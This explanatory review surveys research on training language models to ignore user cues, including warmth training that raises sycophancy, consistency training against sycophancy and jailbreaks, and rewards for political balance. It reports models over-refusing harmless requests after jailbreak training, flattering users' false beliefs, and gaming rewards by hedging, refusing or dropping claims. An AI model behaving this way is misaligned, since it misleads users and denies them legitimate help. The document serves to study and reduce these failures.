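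Training a model to sound friendly can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style while keeping the exact meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

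| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |

This is discouraging, because the training was supposed to change the style and leave the facts alone. The training itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since three of the models made about as many errors as before, or fewer, after training on the same answers in a cold style. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed in four of the five models, so a company could easily miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together but did not test this. Training a model to write for children might carry a similar risk, and a developer should check for it.

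### Three ways to train a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a prompt whether or not it contains a cue. For example, the plain prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and the version with the cue adds "I like answer A." Consistency training methods differ in what they try to match between the two versions.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the output words. The model answers the plain question, and training then makes that same text more probable when the cue is present:

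BCT loss = −log *p*(answer to the plain question | question with cue)

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal state, *h*, as it reads the prompt:

ACT loss = average of |*h*(question with cue) − *h*(question)|²

The average covers every layer of the model and the stretch of text with which both prompts end.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which trains a model to show a chosen trait equally often with and without a cue. If the model picks A in 10 per cent of its answers without the cue and 60 per cent with it, the reward pushes the second figure towards the first. The rest of the response can vary freely.

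*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested BCT and ACT on several Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often Gemini avoided the wrong answer a user had suggested, and how accurate it was when the user suggested nothing.

| Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
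| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Copying an older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

BCT produced a small improvement, while ACT's could be due to chance. Models that started out more sycophantic gained more. Gemma 3 27B went from 67.8 per cent to about 80 per cent with either method and lost no accuracy. Training on a weaker model's answers made Gemini much worse (last row of the table), which is why the model should supply its own.

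Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. On one test, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. On another test, however, the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent. These requests were chosen to look dangerous, so the loss in everyday use would be smaller. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training would help, but warn that a model could learn to ignore too much.

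### Does the model learn which cues matter?

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether models learn to ignore too much. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a fourth method, AttCT, which matches the model's attention to each part of the question. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the 1,213 questions.

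All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. In Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the suggestions' effect, and the other two methods removed about half. In Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least.

The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models adopted both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they adopted both far less often, and by nearly the same amount. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

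In a wider test with different wordings and positions, the methods reduced the effect of correct suggestions 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the effect of wrong ones. For BCT on Llama, the ratio was 3.55 because the method barely reduced the effect of wrong suggestions. No method met Gupta and colleagues' threshold for being selective, which was a ratio of at most 0.5.

The training was also less effective when the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt instead of before the question, where it had always been during training. ACT and AttCT then removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT left Llama more suggestible than before training. RMCT on Llama held up best. This matters for personalisation because cues can appear in many places. A model that has learned to ignore a stored profile above the question might still respond to "I've never trusted nuclear power" below it.

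Inside both models, a few components called attention heads carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their state without the suggestion corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. Training apparently reduced the suggestion's influence but left its route through the model intact.

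The researchers also tried to make BCT selective. One version shifted the training answers towards the suggestion, as if it were usually right. Another used the answer key to correct the model's wrong answers where the suggestion was right. Neither version made BCT selective, and both mostly weakened its effect overall. Training with suggestions at four different positions made BCT work on suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama it halved BCT's effect on those at the front.

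These models were small and answered with a single letter. A user saying "I believe the answer is B" isn't evidence for B, so a model that ignores it even when B is correct may be doing what a shared factual baseline requires. But similar training might teach a model to ignore relevant circumstances, such as "I take warfarin", along with opinions, such as "I oppose nuclear power". Gupta and colleagues didn't test relevant circumstances, and their results give no reason to expect a model to learn the difference by itself.

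### When the answer without the cue is bad

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as it would without the cue, including any mistakes it would make. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models various faults before applying it. One group had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, even wrong ones. ACT raised this group's sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, but the results varied so much between runs that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

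Africa and Mani explain that these models' own answers served as training targets, and many of those answers were already sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well without a cue, and ordinary assistants are closer to those. Across several kinds of consistency training, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in raw Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained as assistants.

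Even a well-behaved assistant's default answers to political questions may not be neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models seem to treat a user with no description as a left-leaning researcher. If a developer trained a model to match its default answers, every user could get the version meant for that researcher. A better target would be a standard answer that someone has checked against the core claims.

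### Rewarding balance instead of identical words

Phan and colleagues, who measured how evenly models frame matched political topics, also trained a model to do it better. For each topic, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. An AI judge then placed the model's answer between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, with the highest reward in the middle:

reward = balance × helpfulness

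Because the method multiplies the two scores, a useless answer scores zero however balanced it is. On a separate set of prompts, the method rewarded helpfulness alone. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, improved from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on framing consistency and from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent on helpfulness. The next best model tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent.

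Phan and colleagues explain that the model needs both rewards. A model rewarded only for balance can hedge or refuse on every topic, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can argue uncritically for whatever the prompt asks. They found that giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness didn't solve this, because framing became more consistent but helpfulness fell by about as much.

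The method compares topics, not users, and the midpoint between two slanted answers isn't always accurate. The researchers suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by using a flattering answer and a contrary one as the two extremes, but they haven't tested this.

### What would identical answers cost?

If a developer used "I'm ten" as the cue, BCT would train the model to give the child the standard text, including "fission" and "pressure vessel". A much more serious problem is that it would also train the model to give the general advice on ibuprofen to a person who takes warfarin.

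ACT has the same problem inside the model. In the earlier two-number example, where the first number stood for the correct answer and the second for personal information, the state was (4, 1). A harmless shift to (4, 4) has an ACT loss of 3² = 9, and a harmful shift to (1, 4) has a loss of 3² + 3² = 18. ACT penalises the harmful shift more, but the loss reaches zero only when the model uses no information about the user.

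Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a more flexible approach, which scores whether two answers stand in the right relation to each other. The relation can be factual agreement, so the words may differ. They also distinguish invariance, where a change in the input should leave the output alone, from equivariance, where it should change the output in a particular way:

invariance: core claims(nuclear question, opponent) = core claims(nuclear question, supporter)

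equivariance: core claims(ibuprofen question, takes warfarin) = core claims(ibuprofen question) + the risk of bleeding

Pres and colleagues add that training needs a goal besides consistency, because a model could otherwise be consistent by giving trivial answers. For example, it could tell every user that nuclear power has advantages and disadvantages.

There are several ways to apply this to personalised answers.

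| Method | Evidence so far | How a model or company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Match claims instead of words | Proposal; RMCT works on answer choices | Leave the same claims out for everyone |
| Reward core claims together with fit to the reader | Proposal; Phan and colleagues tested a similar reward for political balance | Recite the list, or write to please the judge |
| Train on cues that should matter and cues that shouldn't | Tested with right and wrong hints; a proposal for user circumstances | Learn that some kinds of cue always matter |
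| Steer the model while it runs | Tested on three small open models | Remove personalisation from every answer |
| Keep profiles out of factual questions | Proposal | Classify awkward questions as personal |

### Matching and rewarding claims

RMCT could be applied to factual claims if the trait were "compares nuclear power with coal" instead of "chooses A". In the invented audit, training could then get the model to make that comparison equally often for supporters and opponents, while leaving it free to explain using kettles or pressure vessels.

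But it could also close the gap by dropping the comparison from more of the supporters' answers. Gupta and colleagues saw a simple version of this in Gemma, which chose D on 54 per cent of questions without a cue after RMCT. A model that answers D whatever the user suggests will look resistant to most suggestions. The reward therefore has to include both how many core claims the answer contains and how equally different users get them.

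The developer also wants the answer to suit the reader, so it matters how the reward combines the two goals. Suppose a short answer to the child should contain three core claims, and a judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covers those claims and from 0 to 1 on how well it suits the child. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to the child | Coverage | Fit | Coverage + fit | Coverage × fit | Fit, if coverage is complete |
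|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charming story about kettles | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The engineer's answer | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All three claims, in slightly stiff prose | 1 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two claims, in perfect prose | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Adding the scores and multiplying them both give the highest reward to the last answer, which leaves out nuclear waste. Only requiring full coverage, as in the final column, gives the highest reward to the answer with all three claims. But under that rule, a model that rarely includes every claim will rarely get a reward to learn from, so the developer could multiply the scores at first and require full coverage later.

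A refusal scores nothing under the last two rules, but the model could still game the reward, for example by putting all the claims in a dull list after three vivid paragraphs on Chernobyl. Requiring a full clause for each claim wouldn't prevent this, so the reward would also need a judge that compares the framing of the two users' answers, much as Phan and colleagues compare topics. AI judges overlook omissions, and training would push the model towards whatever its judge misses. A different judge, with people checking a sample, should therefore do the final test on questions that weren't used in training.

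### Teaching the model when a cue matters

A model can ignore every cue and lose little if cues are rarely useful in training. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the suggestion was wrong four times out of five. They describe another method, by Qian Wang and others, in which the suggestion is right half the time and the model gets a reward only for correct answers. Models trained this way still do well when the suggestion is right.

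To train a model to handle user cues, a developer could mix two kinds of user pairs. In the first kind, the users differ in a way that shouldn't affect the core claims. In the second, they differ in a relevant circumstance, and the developer rewards the model only if it changes its answer correctly. Wang, Phan and colleagues used a similar mixture in their test on groups and the law.

The easiest shortcut would be to learn that medical details always matter and political opinions never do. To prevent this, the same cue should appear in both roles:

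| Cue | Should change the answer | Shouldn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Can I take ibuprofen? | How many people did Chernobyl kill? |
| Living near a reactor | What should I do if the sirens sound? | Is coal deadlier than nuclear power? |
| Being ten years old | What dose of this medicine is safe? | Did anyone die at Fukushima? |

Recognising that pregnancy affects whether someone should take ibuprofen may be easier for a model than judging whether a stranger's hint is correct, because the model can use its medical knowledge. This is a reason for some optimism, but it needs to be tested in an experiment.

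### Steering the model while it runs

Sun and colleagues, who found that a user's history can interfere with factual recall, also built a fix that doesn't require retraining the model. Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS) first finds the layer where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. A detector then estimates how likely the history is to distort the answer. If the estimate passes a threshold, the hard version of FPPS subtracts the whole shift that the history caused in the model's internal state. In the two-number example, this returns the state from (1, 4) to (4, 1). The soft version nudges the state towards factual recall or towards personal information, depending on the estimate. The mixed version uses the soft method below the threshold and the hard method above it.

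The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a profile of the user.

| Version | Factual questions answered correctly | Personal questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.2% | 47.2% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| Soft | 20.8% | 48.4% |
| Mixed | 75.2% | 46.4% |

The mixed version recovers most of the factual accuracy and makes personal answers barely worse. The gain would be much smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the test to provoke errors. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so a company can apply it to its own models, but outsiders can't apply it to closed ones.

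If the test contained only factual questions, a system could score well by always removing the user's history. Sun and colleagues prevent this by making half the questions personal. But each test question is either factual or personal, while answering "Can I take ibuprofen?" requires both medical facts and the user's history. If the detector treated that question as purely factual, it could remove the mention of warfarin from the user's history.

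### Keeping the profile out

The simplest remedy is to withhold the user's profile from the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest restricting profiles, summarising them differently or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction, though they didn't build such a system. In their tests, models often agreed inappropriately even without a profile, so withholding profiles would solve only part of the problem.

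A complete ban would also hide relevant circumstances, so a developer could instead divide the work into two steps. The model first writes a standard answer from the question alone and checks it against the core claims. It then rewrites that answer, given only the user's language, reading level and relevant circumstances. Neither step uses the user's politics, religion or favourite newspapers. A final check compares the claims in the two versions, because the warmth experiment showed that changing the style can also affect the facts.

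This approach still requires a way to select which of a user's circumstances are relevant. If the selection is too narrow, the person on warfarin gets the same answer as everyone else. If it is too broad, "worried about radiation" may be included as a medical detail and reveal the opponent's views. A company might also classify "Should I worry about living near a reactor?" as a personal question because users like personalised answers. An outside auditor could detect this with a paired-user comparison.

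Filtering a user's profile leaves any cues in the question itself, such as the hostile wording of "How can they still claim these reactors are safe?" The developer could have software reword the question neutrally for the first step and restore the original for the second, so that the model can address its premise. Otherwise, the model must learn in training to give this user the same core claims as everyone else.
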